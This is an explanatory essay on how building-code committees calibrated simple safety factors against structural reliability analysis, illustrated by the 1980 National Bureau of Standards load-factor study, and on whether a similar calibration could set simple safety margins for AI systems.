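# Calibrating simple AI safety margins against rigorous reliability analysis

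## Safety factors, reliability analysis and the case for linking them

A safety factor is the required ratio of a structure's strength to the load its designer expects it to carry. Building codes list these factors, and an engineer can apply one with a few lines of arithmetic. In structural reliability analysis, which is slower, the analyst treats loads and strengths as uncertain and estimates the probability that the structure fails. Since the 1970s, committees that write building codes have used reliability analysis to set safety factors, a procedure engineers call calibration. Regulators and developers of AI systems also have some rules that are easy to apply and some analyses that take a lot of work. Whether calibration could link these too depends on how the method works.

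### A factor chosen by judgement

For most of the twentieth century, structural engineers used allowable stress design. They calculated the stress (force per unit of area) that the expected loads would produce inside a beam or column. The design passed if that stress stayed below a fixed fraction of the yield stress, the stress at which steel begins to deform permanently. A limit of 60% of yield implies a safety factor of 1/0.6, or 5/3. Nobody knew how likely a building that met this standard was to fail. The 5/3 was a value judgement that the standard-writers based on past experience, according to *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a history from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

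Engineers' judgement of the right safety factor changed over the years. *History of Steel Beam Design*, by the steel engineer Theodore Galambos, lists the American factors against yielding in beams: 2.00 in 1890, 1.72 in 1918, 1.83 in the first specification of the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) in 1923, 1.65 from 1936 and 1.67 in the 1960s. AISC lowered the factor in 1936 after 13 years of use had persuaded engineers that 1.83 was too high. According to NIST, such judgement works well while a technology is stable or evolves slowly and the people writing the standard have time to learn from experience.

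A single factor also gives uneven protection, even where experience supports it. A 1980 study of American load requirements by the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) illustrates this with two concrete roofs that carry the same snow and meet the same allowable stress, though one is much heavier. Engineers can predict a roof's own weight far better than they can predict snow. Most of the load on the heavy roof is therefore well known, so that roof is less likely to fail than the light one.

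In the other, more alarming example, the weight of a structure squeezes its base at 400 pounds per square inch, while the design wind pulls on the same spot at 500. The net pull is 100 and the material can withstand 200, so the safety factor is 2. If the wind load rises by only 20%, its pull becomes 600 and the net pull reaches the material's limit of 200. The National Bureau of Standards noted that engineers had blamed this mechanism for the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England.

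### Load, resistance and the probability of failure

Reliability analysis begins by separating what acts on a structure from what the structure can withstand. The load effect, Q, might be the bending moment that people, furniture and the floor's own weight produce in a beam. The resistance, R, is then the largest bending moment the beam can take. Both are random, because steel varies from batch to batch and nobody knows what the heaviest load of the next 50 years will be. The structure fails when R is less than Q, so the failure probability is P(R < Q).

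Engineers define failure by a limit state, the condition beyond which a structure counts as having failed. Ultimate limit states involve the collapse of all or part of the structure. Serviceability limit states involve loss of use, for example through cracking, sagging, vibration or, in a water tank, leaking.

Alfred Freudenthal pointed out in *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* that the ratio of resistance to load is a random quantity with a distribution of values. The old safety factor therefore loses much of its meaning, because any single figure only indicates where that distribution lies, as an average does. He wanted to replace the factor altogether with the probability of failure.

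Calculating that probability was difficult, and engineers developed a shortcut. Failure means that R/Q falls below 1, or equivalently that its natural logarithm, ln(R/Q), falls below zero. One can therefore ask how far the average of ln(R/Q) sits above zero, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. The answer is the reliability index, β:

β = ln(mean R / mean Q) / √(V_R² + V_Q²)

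V is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, so V = 0.10 means a typical scatter of 10% around the mean. The formula assumes that R and Q vary independently. If both are also lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow the bell curve, the failure probability is Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The National Bureau of Standards gives this approximation for V below about 0.30.

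A steel floor beam illustrates the formula. *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (Galambos, 1981) compares designs for a beam that runs continuously over two 28-foot spans. One design has a nominal strength of 3,636 kip-inches (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). Real beams are stronger on average, because beams of this type carried 1.06 times the predicted load in 41 tests, and delivered steel yields at about 1.05 times the specified stress. Multiplying these ratios gives 1.11, so the mean resistance is about 4,040 kip-inches. The mean load effect is 2,333 kip-inches.

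The scatter in R comes from three sources, with coefficients of variation of 0.07 for the theory, 0.10 for the material and 0.05 for the dimensions. The square root of the sum of their squares is V_R = 0.13. For the load, V_Q = 0.11. The calculation is then:

β = ln(4,040 / 2,333) / √(0.13² + 0.11²) = 0.55 / 0.17 ≈ 3.2

This corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 10,000. The ratio of mean strength to mean load is 1.73, but this ratio alone does not determine the failure probability. If both coefficients of variation were twice as large, the same ratio would give a β of about 1.6 and a failure probability of about 5 in 100.

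The AISC specification of 1978 also allowed a different route to a design for this floor, based on allowable stress, and it led to a beam with 24% more steel. That beam's β is about 5.3, or roughly 6 failures in 100 million. Two designs that satisfied the same specification thus differed in calculated risk by a factor of about ten thousand, and neither check would have revealed it to the designer. (Galambos printed somewhat higher indices, 3.5 and 5.6, after using a strength ratio of 1.17 where the listed data give 1.11.)

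Because β compresses such a wide range of probabilities into small numbers, a few reference points are useful:

| Reliability index β | Failure probability Φ(−β) | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.3 in 100 | 1 in 44 |
| 3.0 | 1.3 in 1,000 | 1 in 740 |
| 3.7 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,300 |
| 4.2 | 1.3 in 100,000 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 4.7 | 1.3 in 1 million | 1 in 770,000 |

Each of these numbers must be stated for a period of time. The load statistics for the floor beam cover 50 years, whereas *Target Reliability*, guidance from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), gives its values per year. A β of 3.2 over 50 years is a very different level of safety from a β of 3.2 in any one year.

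The probabilities also need to be interpreted cautiously. The National Bureau of Standards called them "notional" where the true distributions are unknown, and advised using them to compare designs, not to forecast how many buildings will collapse. Galambos said that actual structural failures result from errors and omissions, which the calculation leaves out. Broccardo and Royset observe in *Beyond the Design Point* that two systems can have equal failure probabilities but fail by different mechanisms, with very different severity in the worst cases.

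### Who can afford which check

An engineer can therefore check a beam by applying a printed factor, calculating an approximate β, or carrying out a full probabilistic analysis. Applying the factor takes minutes and requires no statistics. Calculating an approximate β requires the mean and coefficient of variation of every important variable. A full analysis requires complete probability distributions and a way to add up the probability of every combination of values that leads to failure.

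Rigorous reliability analysis quickly becomes computationally demanding. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, estimates that direct numerical integration can handle perhaps seven to ten random variables, and only if a simple formula describes the limit state. The usual alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random loads and strengths and counts the failures. The rarer the failure, the more runs this takes. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within about 10% takes around 100 million runs of plain simulation, and each run may require a large structural model. Specialised sampling methods need fewer runs, but large systems can still be cumbersome to analyse.

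Approximate methods avoid most of this work by searching for the most likely combination of values at which the structure fails, then treating the boundary between safety and failure as flat near that point. With 20 variables, each round of the search takes 21 runs of the model. The National Bureau of Standards found that five rounds were normally enough, which makes about 105 runs instead of 100 million.

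This saving reduces accuracy. For one steel beam, an early version of the approximation gave a β of 3.97 when the analysts wrote the limit state in terms of strength and 4.28 when they wrote it in terms of stress, although the beam was the same. An improved method removed the inconsistency and gave 5.14. Engineers accept approximation within limits. JCSS's *Reliability* recommends that an approximate method should not overstate β by more than 5% of the target. A committee also has to check its rigorous analysis before using it to set a factor.

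Few design offices could do a full reliability analysis for every beam, and they do not have to. In Galambos's hierarchy, design offices use printed factors, code-writers use the approximate β to develop those factors, and researchers and designers of special structures use full probabilistic analysis. The international standard ISO 2394 makes a related division. Engineers use printed design values for usual situations and explicit reliability calculations for cases with unusual uncertainties, as Köhler (2020) explains in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*. For exceptional structures, they also weigh the consequences of failure. The more detailed methods are used to verify or calibrate the simpler ones.

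This arrangement keeps the work manageable. The committee does the elaborate analysis once, on a wide sample of designs, and thousands of designers then use the result without calculating any probabilities.

Some engineers doubt that the probabilities deserve this role because they think data are too scarce for probabilistic methods, and they would rather keep the traditional codes. The JCSS concedes that data are often scarce but replies that this affects both approaches, since someone who picks 5/3 by judgement has no better data than the analyst. The reply is fair, but the analyst's probabilities may still be guesses. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) takes a middle position. It argues that probabilistic analysis helps to set priorities and compare safety measures, but that safety factors remain indispensable against dangers to which nobody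 can assign a meaningful probability. On this view, a committee should calibrate the part of a factor that covers measurable variation and admit that some of the remainder is still judgement.

Calibration need not change a safety factor very much. Duncan, Fenves and Iwankiw (2006), in *Determination of Allowable Strength Design Safety Factors in the 2005 AISC Specification*, derive the factor for yielding in beams by dividing 1.5, an average multiplier on the loads, by 0.90, a reduction applied to the strength. The result is 1.67, the same as in the 1960s, partly because the committees aimed to preserve the average level of safety in existing practice. A designer could do the same arithmetic in 2005 as in 1963, but by then the profession had an estimate of the reliability that the factor provided and a method for revising the factor.

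### The same question for AI

Some AI rules already work by comparing one number with another. A regulator can impose duties on any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and a developer can require extra safeguards once a model's test score comes within a chosen margin of a capability threshold. Researchers also have rigorous analyses, but for narrow properties. They can sometimes prove that no change to an image below a stated size will alter a classifier's answer, or calculate an upper bound on how often a system fails on inputs from a fixed source. These results depend on their assumptions and usually take far more work than checking a score against a limit.

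Little connects the rules to the analyses. A gap below a capability threshold is much like the old 5/3: it may be sensible, but it does not come with a failure probability, or with an estimate of how far that probability would fall if the gap were twice as wide. AI also changes too quickly for standard-writers to rely on decades of experience, and some of its possible failures are too serious to learn from by trial and error. Could a standards body, regulator or developer run the expensive analysis once, on a sample of AI systems, and use it to set a margin that everyone else can check cheaply? Answering that involves the following steps, in order:

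1. Examine how the 1980 building-code study fitted simple factors to a reliability target.
2. Define what counts as failure for an AI system, and decide how rare it must be.
3. Choose a simple check that people can apply routinely.
4. Choose a rigorous analysis, and establish what it can prove or estimate and at what cost.
5. Run both on a reference set of systems, fit the margin, and test the fit.
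6. Find out what happens to the margin when attackers, developers or the models themselves influence the conditions. Structural engineering offers limited help here: Vrouwenvelder sets vandalism and terrorism aside as extremely difficult to model, because the people responsible generally want the load to exceed the resistance.
7. Decide which changes in systems or their use should trigger a revision of the margin.
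8. Judge which safety decisions the resulting margin can support.

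## How a building-code committee fitted simple factors to a reliability target

In the summer of 1979 Bruce Ellingwood, a research engineer at the National Bureau of Standards, brought Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell, three other specialists in structural reliability, to the bureau. They wanted to replace the single safety factor with a short list of factors that American designers could use with any common building material. The bureau published their study in June 1980. It includes the statistics, the targets, the fitting formula and the places where the team departed from the best-fitting numbers, so readers can check the whole calibration.

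### Why the load factors had to be shared

The idea was about ten years old. *A Probabilistic Basis for a Deterministic Code* (Benjamin and Lind, 1969) discussed how probabilistic calculations could support a code that contains no probabilities itself. In the same year, *A Probability-Based Structural Code* (Cornell, 1969) proposed a framework that needed only means and coefficients of variation, and used coefficients of variation even for workmanship and simplified analysis, which are matters of professional judgement. *Consistent Partial Safety Factors* (Lind, 1971) showed how to calibrate partial factors (separate factors for each load and for strength) so that reliability stays nearly constant across structural members. *Practical Approach to Code Calibration* (Siu, Parimi and Lind, 1975) then applied calibration to the proposed Canadian building code, using a reference set of designs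 covering four construction technologies and 11 limit states.

In the United States the work began with steel. By 1978 Galambos and his colleagues had drafted rules of this kind, and several design offices had tried them. The loads were the difficulty, because the steel, concrete and timber committees would probably have arrived at different factors for the same snow load if each had calibrated alone.

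Köhler (2020), in *Calibration*, explains why with the simplest case, in which load and strength both follow the bell curve. The ideal factor on the mean load is

1 + α β V_Q, where α = σ_Q / √(σ_R² + σ_Q²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the load effect Q or the resistance R. A material with more variable strength has a larger σ_R, which makes α smaller and lowers the ideal load factor, even though the snow load is the same. A designer who used concrete slabs, a steel frame and aluminium walls in one building would therefore have needed three different factors for every load.

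Ellingwood's team found that this dependence was weak enough to allow one set of load factors for all materials. The national standard on design loads, A58, would therefore contain the common load factors, and the committee for each material would choose its own resistance factor, a number usually below 1 that reduces the calculated strength.

### Collecting the statistics

The team first gathered a mean and a coefficient of variation for each load and each type of strength. They expressed every mean as a ratio to the nominal value, which is the value the code specifies for design. For a compact steel beam, one stocky enough to yield fully before it buckles, they calculated the strength ratio the same way as the floor beam's 1.11. It came to 1.07, with a coefficient of variation of 0.13.

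For dead load, the permanent weight of the building, the committee used a mean of 1.05 times the nominal value and a coefficient of variation of 0.10. For the 50-year maximum live load, the weight of people, furniture and other movable things, it used a mean equal to the nominal value and a coefficient of 0.25. Wind and earthquake loads varied more. The coefficient was 0.37 for the 50-year wind load, based on records at seven sites, and above 1 for earthquake load.

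Some of these figures owe more to judgement than to measurement. The 1.05 for dead load reflects a feeling among design professionals that designers tend to underestimate the weight of their buildings. The 0.25 for live load is a more striking case. Load surveys and the models built on them gave a scatter of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. To this the team added 0.20 for uncertainty in modelling the 50-year maximum and 0.05 for uncertainty in the structural analysis, both of them professional estimates. If the surveys give 0.14, the total is:

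√(0.14² + 0.20² + 0.05²) = 0.25

The 0.20, which is an expert judgement, contributes almost two-thirds of the variance under the square root. The safety factor therefore still depends on expert judgement, but the calibration made part of that judgement a visible input, so another engineer can dispute the 0.20 and recalculate.

### Measuring the safety of existing designs

The team next calculated the reliability index, β, for designs that only just satisfied the codes of 1979. The designs covered steel, reinforced and prestressed concrete, aluminium, masonry and glued-laminated timber, with varying mixes of loads.

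The team needed a rule for combining loads, because the heaviest snow and the strongest wind of 50 years are unlikely to arrive in the same hour. They used what engineers call Turkstra's rule, which assumes that the combined load is greatest when one load reaches its 50-year maximum while the others are at everyday values. The everyday live load in an office is about 12 pounds per square foot, compared with a basic design value of 50. The rule can be slightly unsafe when two loads come near their peaks together, but the team judged it a good approximation and much easier to supply with data than the alternatives.

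The results varied widely:

| Existing design | Load | β over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steel beam | Dead and live | 2.5 |
| Concrete beam | Dead and live | 2.8 |
| Steel beam | Dead and snow | 2.9 |
| Concrete beam | Dead and snow | 3.1 |
| Concrete beam in shear, minimum reinforcement | Dead and live | 2.0 |
| Brick wall, inspected workmanship | Dead and live | 7.4 |
| Brick wall, uninspected workmanship | Dead and live | 4.7 |
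| Steel beam, Boston | Dead, live and earthquake | 2.0 |
| Steel beam, Los Angeles | Dead, live and earthquake | 1.5 |

For most beams, β fell as the live or snow load grew relative to the dead load. The two concrete roofs illustrated this weakness of a single factor. The table also shows differences in β that no committee had chosen. A β of 7.4 corresponds to a failure probability below one in ten trillion. That figure is only notional, but it suggests that designers were giving brick walls much more spare strength than steel beams.

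### Reading off the targets

The team wanted new buildings to be about as safe overall as existing ones, because codes change cautiously and engineers generally considered their ordinary designs satisfactory. Many beams and columns under the most common loads had a β between 2.5 and 3.0. The team therefore set a target β of 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow. It chose 2.5 for combinations with wind and 1.75 for those with earthquakes. These targets correspond to notional 50-year failure probabilities of about 1 in 740, 1 in 160 and 1 in 25.

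Even if past practice deserves this authority, it left the team some choice. They chose a target of 3.0 from the top of the range they were working with, so the new rule would require slightly more strength than the old codes where live load dominates and less where dead load does. They also stated that these targets served only to set the load factors, so a committee for a particular material could still aim higher or lower.

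### Choosing the form of the rule

Before fitting any values, the team had to decide how many factors the rule would contain. They compared this choice to multiple regression. Each additional factor lets the simple rule follow the target more closely but gives the designer more work.

They counted the work that existing formats might create for a building with dead, live, wind and snow loads. The Canadian code could lead to 14 combinations of loads, and a European model code to 32. The format that Galambos and his colleague Ravindra had proposed for steel needed four, because it named the important combinations explicitly. The team built on this shorter format. For dead and live load, the check is:

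φ R_n ≥ γ_D D_n + γ_L L_n

R_n, D_n and L_n are the nominal strength, dead load and live load. The resistance factor is φ, and γ_D and γ_L are the load factors.

### Fitting the factors

No fixed set of factors can reach the target exactly in every building. The team therefore looked for the set that came closest on average. For each ratio of live to dead load, they calculated the nominal strength that would give exactly the target β. They also calculated the nominal strength that the simple rule would require. They then chose the factors that minimised

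Σ p_i (R_i^target − R_i^rule)²

where p_i is the weight given to load situation i, meaning its share of real designs. For steel beams they put 35% of the weight on a live load twice the dead load and only 3% on a live load five times the dead load. Concrete is heavier, so its weights were concentrated at lower ratios.

The β formula for lognormal load and strength can approximately reproduce the fit. With the steel-beam statistics and load factors fixed at 1.2 and 1.6, a resistance factor of 0.81 gives the smallest weighted squared gap. The table below lists the strengths for this fit as multiples of the dead load.

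| Live load / dead load | Weight | Strength needed for β = 3.0 | Strength the rule requires | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 2.39 | 2.47 | +3% |
| 1 | 20% | 3.34 | 3.46 | +3% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 4.35 | 4.44 | +2% |
| 2 | 35% | 5.38 | 5.43 | +1% |
| 3 | 7% | 7.50 | 7.41 | −1% |
| 5 | 3% | 11.78 | 11.36 | −4% |

The simple rule gives a required strength within 4% of the one from the reliability analysis. It is slightly too high at low ratios and too low at high ratios, which few steel beams have.

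The team's own answer was 0.78 instead of 0.81. Their more exact analysis treated the 50-year live load as an extreme-value variable, which makes very high loads more likely than the lognormal formula does. With factors of 1.2, 1.6 and 0.78, β at a ratio of 2 is about 3.2 by the lognormal formula, but about 3.0 with the extreme-value distribution.

The weights were the team's best estimates and were not based on extensive data. The team tested how much this mattered and found that the best factors depended far more on the range of load ratios included than on how the weight was spread within that range. When assembling a reference set, then, deciding which cases to include deserves more effort than refining how common each one is.

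Squaring the gap also penalises a beam that is 5% too strong as much as one that is 5% too weak. The team knew of alternatives, such as penalising unsafe errors more heavily or minimising a building's total lifetime cost, but considered a simple formula most appropriate for a first attempt.

### Where judgement overrode the optimum

*Probability Based Load Criteria* (Ellingwood, MacGregor and colleagues, 1982) describes the fitting as a constrained optimisation. Several constraints came from what designers would accept.

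Dead load is so predictable that the best factor for it was only about 1.10. That was much lower than in any code the team knew, and they doubted that the profession would accept it, so they fixed the factor at 1.2 before fitting the others.

With 1.2 in place, the best pair for a steel beam under dead and live load was a resistance factor of 0.96 and a live-load factor of 2.10. Other materials preferred other pairs:

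| Member under dead and live load | Target β | Best resistance factor | Best live-load factor | Best resistance factor with 1.2 and 1.6 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel beam | 3.0 | 0.96 | 2.10 | 0.78 |
| Concrete beam, higher-strength reinforcement | 3.0 | 0.87 | 1.83 | 0.81 |
| Concrete beam, lower-strength reinforcement | 3.0 | 0.82 | 1.61 | 0.81 |
| Glued-laminated timber beam | 2.5 | 0.59 | 1.38 | 0.66 |
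| Brick wall | 5.0 | 0.52 | 2.45 | 0.41 |

The team wanted a single load factor for both live load and snow, and resistance factors near 0.80 to 0.85 for steel and concrete beams. Resistance factors well below 1 would leave the material committees room for later adjustments. Live-load factors of 1.6 and 1.7 both met these conditions, and the team picked 1.6 because it gave the committees slightly more freedom.

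Lowering the resistance factor from 0.96 to 0.78 and the live load factor from 2.10 to 1.6 affects steel design much less than the individual changes suggest, because the required strength depends only on the load factors divided by the resistance factor. The best-fitting factors require a strength of 1.25 times the dead load plus 2.19 times the live load, while the adopted factors require 1.54 times the dead load plus 2.05 times the live load. When the live load is twice the dead load, the most common case for steel, both come to about 5.6 times the dead load. The adopted factors require about 9% more strength when the live load is half the dead load and 3% less when it is five times the dead load.

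The committee could therefore satisfy the profession with little loss of accuracy, provided it refitted the resistance factor after setting the others. If it had raised 1.10 to 1.2 without changing anything else, it would have added strength to every design without any calculated reason.

The team also adjusted the results for wind, earthquakes and snow. For steel beams under wind, the unrestricted fit gave a wind factor of 1.71 and a resistance factor of 1.11. A resistance factor above 1 would treat a beam as stronger than its nominal strength, and the team also thought the resistance factor should not change with the type of load. They chose a wind factor of 1.3. For earthquakes, they replaced a best fit of about 2.3 with 1.5. The analysis suggested that designers could ignore snow during an earthquake, but the team kept 20% of the snow load because leaving it out seemed unwise in places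 with heavy snow.

The published rule consists of six checks, and the design must pass all of them:

| Loads considered | Factored load |
|---|---|
| Dead load | 1.4 D |
| Dead and live | 1.2 D + 1.6 L |
| Dead and snow, with some live load or wind | 1.2 D + 1.6 S + (0.5 L or 0.8 W) |
| Dead and wind, with some live load | 1.2 D + 1.3 W + 0.5 L |
| Dead and earthquake, with some live load or snow | 1.2 D + 1.5 E + (0.5 L or 0.2 S) |
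| Wind or earthquake acting against dead load | 0.9 D − (1.3 W or 1.5 E) |

The last line deals with the most alarming fault of the single factor. In the earlier example, the weight contributed 400 pounds per square inch, the wind contributed 500, and the limit on the net pull was 200, so the old check gave a safety factor of 2. Under the new check, the designer counts only 90% of the helpful weight, or 360, and raises the wind to 650. The design fails because the net pull is now 290, which is above the limit.

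### One factor compared with three

Separate factors help when the mix of loads changes. The next table shows the results of applying the lognormal formula to a steel beam that exactly meets each of two rules under the same nominal loads. The first rule is the old safety factor of 5/3, and the second uses load factors of 1.2 and 1.6 with a resistance factor of 0.78.

| Live load / dead load | β, single factor of 5/3 | Failure probability | β, three factors | Failure probability |
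|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,600 | 3.3 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 1 in 1,800 | 3.4 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1 in 700 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1 in 250 | 3.2 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1 in 100 | 3.0 | 1 in 750 |

The least safe beam is about 26 times as likely to fail as the safest with the single factor, and about four times as likely with three factors. Using the extreme-value distribution for live load would lower β by about 0.2 for the three-factor beams at the higher ratios, but the pattern would be similar.

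Part of the improvement comes from using more steel, since the three-factor rule requires 18% more strength at a ratio of 5. A committee could also have raised the single factor, but it would have needed a factor of 1.96 to reach a β of 3.0 at that ratio. Beams with little live load would then have had a β of 4.4 and about 20% more strength than the three-factor rule requires. A single factor has to be large enough for the least predictable case, so it makes every other design stronger than the target requires.

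The team's own comparison shows a smaller gain because it also covers snow and wind and starts from the codes as designers used them. For a representative set of steel beams, β ranged from 2.1 to 3.1 under the old specification and from 2.5 to 3.0 under the new load factors with a resistance factor of 0.85.

### The procedure in general form

Twenty-two years later Sørensen (2002), in *Optimal, reliability-based code calibration*, set out the procedure in seven steps that do not depend on any particular code:

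1. Define the scope, meaning the class of structures and the types of failure that the code covers.
2. Define the objective, usually a target β or failure probability.
3. Choose the format, including the number of factors.
4. Identify typical failure modes, and choose probability distributions for the loads and strengths.
5. Define how to measure closeness to the target.
6. Calculate the factors that come closest.
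7. Verify the result and settle the final factors.

The 1980 study includes all of these steps, but in a different order. The team took the target in step 2 from existing designs, so they needed the statistics from step 4 first. The target therefore depends on those statistics. If a committee derives a target of 3.0 with one set of distributions and then checks new designs with another, the comparison is meaningless. Sørensen warns that target reliabilities are closely linked to the distributions used to derive them.

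His main departure is in step 5. He measures the gap in β or failure probability instead of strength, and allows a committee to penalise unsafe errors more than safe ones or to set a minimum β for every failure mode. This is worth considering because, from a target of 3.0, a drop of 0.5 in β adds about 49 failures per 10,000 structures, while a rise of 0.5 removes only about 11. A formula that treats the two errors as equal can therefore meet the target on average and still permit more failures than the target implies.

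Sørensen's worked example has 54 cases, combining three materials, two kinds of variable load and nine mixtures of permanent and variable load. He fits the factors for three targets. Raising the target β from 3.8 to 4.8 makes the calculated failure probability about 90 times smaller. The factor on environmental loads such as wind rises from 1.39 to 1.83, and the factor that divides the strength of steel rises from 1.11 to 1.16. Where the load is almost entirely environmental, a steel member needs about 38% more strength. That increase is small compared with the calculated reduction in failure probability, which depends on the assumed distributions remaining accurate for loads and strengths so extreme that few records contain them.

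Step 7 is less demanding than the word "verify" suggests. In Sørensen's account, the committee treats the calculated factors as a first guess and settles the final ones using engineering judgement and tradition. He cautions that combining traditional factors with calculated ones may cause problems, so it mattered that the 1980 team refitted the resistance factors after fixing the load factors at 1.2 and 1.6. The team verified the new rule by recalculating β with the same statistics and methods that had produced it, which confirmed that the simple rule reproduced the analysis. The profession relied on its long experience with similar designs to judge whether the analysis described real buildings, which the recalculation could not confirm.

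### How the rule won acceptance

The A58 committee worked by consensus and ballot, and its members came from research, industry, building-code groups and trade associations. The steel committee could hardly have written load factors for concrete, and Galambos recalled that the problem needed a broader view than any group concerned with one material could take. The bureau, which ran the A58 committee's secretariat, had no commercial interest in any material. Before publication, representatives of ten bodies, including the aluminium, brick, concrete, steel and timber associations, spent a day at the bureau advising the team.

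In a later history for NIST, Ellingwood argued that the project would probably have failed if the bureau's building centre had not managed it, because engineers saw the centre as representing the whole profession. He led the work himself, so he was not a neutral witness, but the division of responsibility supports his view. Each material committee received charts that related its resistance factor to β, and could choose a level of safety without reopening the argument about loads. For example, the team's illustrative values for concrete used a β of 3.0 for members that bend visibly before they fail and 3.5 for those that fail suddenly.

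The steel committee used this freedom to choose factors that fall short of the target. Under the 1980 statistics, a steel beam needs a resistance factor of about 0.8 to reach a β of 3.0. The draft steel specification of 1981 used 0.85, which gives about 2.7 or 2.8, and the 0.90 in the 2005 specification would give about 2.5. The published target therefore did not guarantee the reliability of each material, and judging how safe a steel beam is requires looking at the factor the committee chose.

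The new rule also changed existing practice little. With a resistance factor of 0.85, a typical steel roof beam needed 4% more strength than before and a typical floor beam 4% less, although some beams under strong wind needed up to 18% more. A58 adopted the load factors in 1982. The steel specification followed in 1986, 17 years after Cornell's first proposal, and the timber and concrete specifications did so in the 1990s. According to Ellingwood, the load factors remained essentially unchanged for about two decades.

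### What the team left unsettled

In the calculations, buildings were less safe against wind and earthquakes than against gravity. The team kept this difference in its targets but suspected that part of it was an artefact. Walls and cladding share wind loads with the frame in ways that the simplified calculations ignore, and buildings did not seem to have the problems that the low β would imply.

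Earthquakes were a harder problem because the codes defined failure differently for them. Designers checked the strength of individual members, but the codes were meant to prevent life-threatening damage across the whole building. The team had to link the two with an existing adjustment for how far a structure can deform before it fails. Part of the gap between 3.0 and 1.75 may therefore reflect the different definition of failure, and the calculation cannot show how much.

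The team set out four possible responses for the profession:

- Show that the usual wind and earthquake calculations understate the true safety.
- Show that safety against gravity loads is higher than it needs to be.
- Explain why less safety is appropriate for wind and earthquakes.
- Raise the wind and earthquake loads, or their factors.

The team saw arguments for and against each option and decided that a technical report was the wrong place to choose. That decision led to a lower wind factor where wind acts against a building's own weight. For that case, the team aimed for a β of 2.0 and arrived at a factor of 1.3. Aiming for 2.5, the target for wind acting together with gravity, would have required 1.5.

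## Deciding what counts as failure and how rare it must be

Ellingwood's team left it to the profession to decide whether buildings should be less safe against wind than against gravity. The profession has since chosen to treat the two equally. ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' load standard and the successor to A58, uses reliability under dead and live load as the benchmark for every other load except earthquakes, according to Structure magazine's *Are Target Performance Objectives Consistent with Recent Damage Observations?* To set such a target, a committee has to decide which event counts as failure and then how often it may happen.

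### Which event the probability describes

Engineers still define failure differently for earthquakes than for other loads. Under ASCE 7, a building should have about a 1% chance of collapsing in an earthquake over 50 years, or roughly 2 in 10,000 a year. For other loads, failure means that any single member reaches its limit. Structure magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* gives the usual target for these loads as 3 in 100,000 a year. The earthquake target therefore permits a worse kind of failure about seven times as often.

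A beam can reach its limit without bringing down the building, because most structures have reserve strength and other paths for the load. Ghosn, Frangopol and colleagues say in *Reliability-Based Performance Indicators for Structural Members* that many codes state their targets as a reliability index, β, partly because the word "failure" suggests a collapse.

A failure probability also gives every failure the same weight. Suppose a system has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a fault that costs $10,000, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of one that costs $10 million. The small fault makes up 91% of the failure probability but only 1% of the expected loss. An engineer trying to reduce the number of failures would fix the small fault first, even though fixing the large one would reduce losses far more. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) makes this point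 in general form, using two failure states where the more likely one costs less. *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design* (2025) proposes a second index, alongside β, for how bad a failure is when it occurs. Building codes handle severity more crudely, by setting stricter targets where failure would do more harm.

### Three sources of a target

The 1980 team took its targets from existing designs, and most code committees still do, though not all in the same way. Ghosn and colleagues describe using the average β of a representative set of satisfactory structures. Nowak and Kaszyńska, in *Target Reliability for New, Existing and Historical Structures*, would allow the minimum because, they argue, a code is adequate, and possibly conservative, if nobody has reported problems with the structures it produced. For the steel beams of the old specification, whose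 β ran from 2.1 to 3.1, setting the target at the minimum would permit almost four times as many failures as setting it at the midpoint.

Calibrating to practice makes the result less sensitive to errors in the assumed load distribution, because those errors affect the old designs and the new ones alike and much of their effect cancels. But, as Köhler points out, a committee that only compares new designs with old ones never learns how safe either is.

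A committee can instead look for the cheapest level of safety, counting both the cost of construction and the expected cost of failure. Extra strength is worth buying until its yearly cost equals the yearly loss it prevents. In Köhler's simplified version, this happens when

C_I (r + ω) = (C_0 + H) × (fall in annual failure probability per unit of k)

Here k is the ratio of mean strength to mean load, and C_I is the cost of raising k by 1. r is the interest rate, and ω is the yearly chance that the building becomes obsolete. C_0 is the cost of rebuilding, and H covers all other damage from a failure.

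Suppose a building costs $10 million and its collapse would do another $30 million of damage. C_I is $300,000, the interest rate is 3%, and the expected life is 50 years, so ω is 2%. With coefficients of variation of 0.15 for strength and 0.20 for the heaviest load of the year, the lognormal formula gives a best k of about 2.6, which makes the annual failure probability about 6 in 100,000. If extra strength cost a tenth as much, the best k would be about 3.0 and the probability about 6 in a million. The cost of extra strength can therefore affect the target failure probability as much as the damage from a failure does.

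The cheapest design may still expose people to too much danger, so some committees also limit the risk to life. They require designers to keep adding strength as long as doing so costs less per life saved than society can afford. Köhler lists the affordable amount as $2.8 million for the United States and $48,000 for Mali, at 3% interest and 2008 incomes. He stresses that these amounts measure what an economy can spend on reducing risk, not the value of a person.

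If a collapse of the same building would kill five people, the American figure allows an annual failure probability of up to 1.7 in 10,000. The cheapest design already meets that limit, so the building can be designed to minimize cost. If a collapse would kill 50 people, the limit drops to 1.7 in 100,000, and the building has to be safer than the cheapest design.

### The targets engineers use

JCSS derived its recommended targets mainly from cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures. The targets are for a one-year period and cover the collapse of all or part of a structure. The probabilities below are calculated from β.

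| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,100) | 3.7 (1 in 9,300) |
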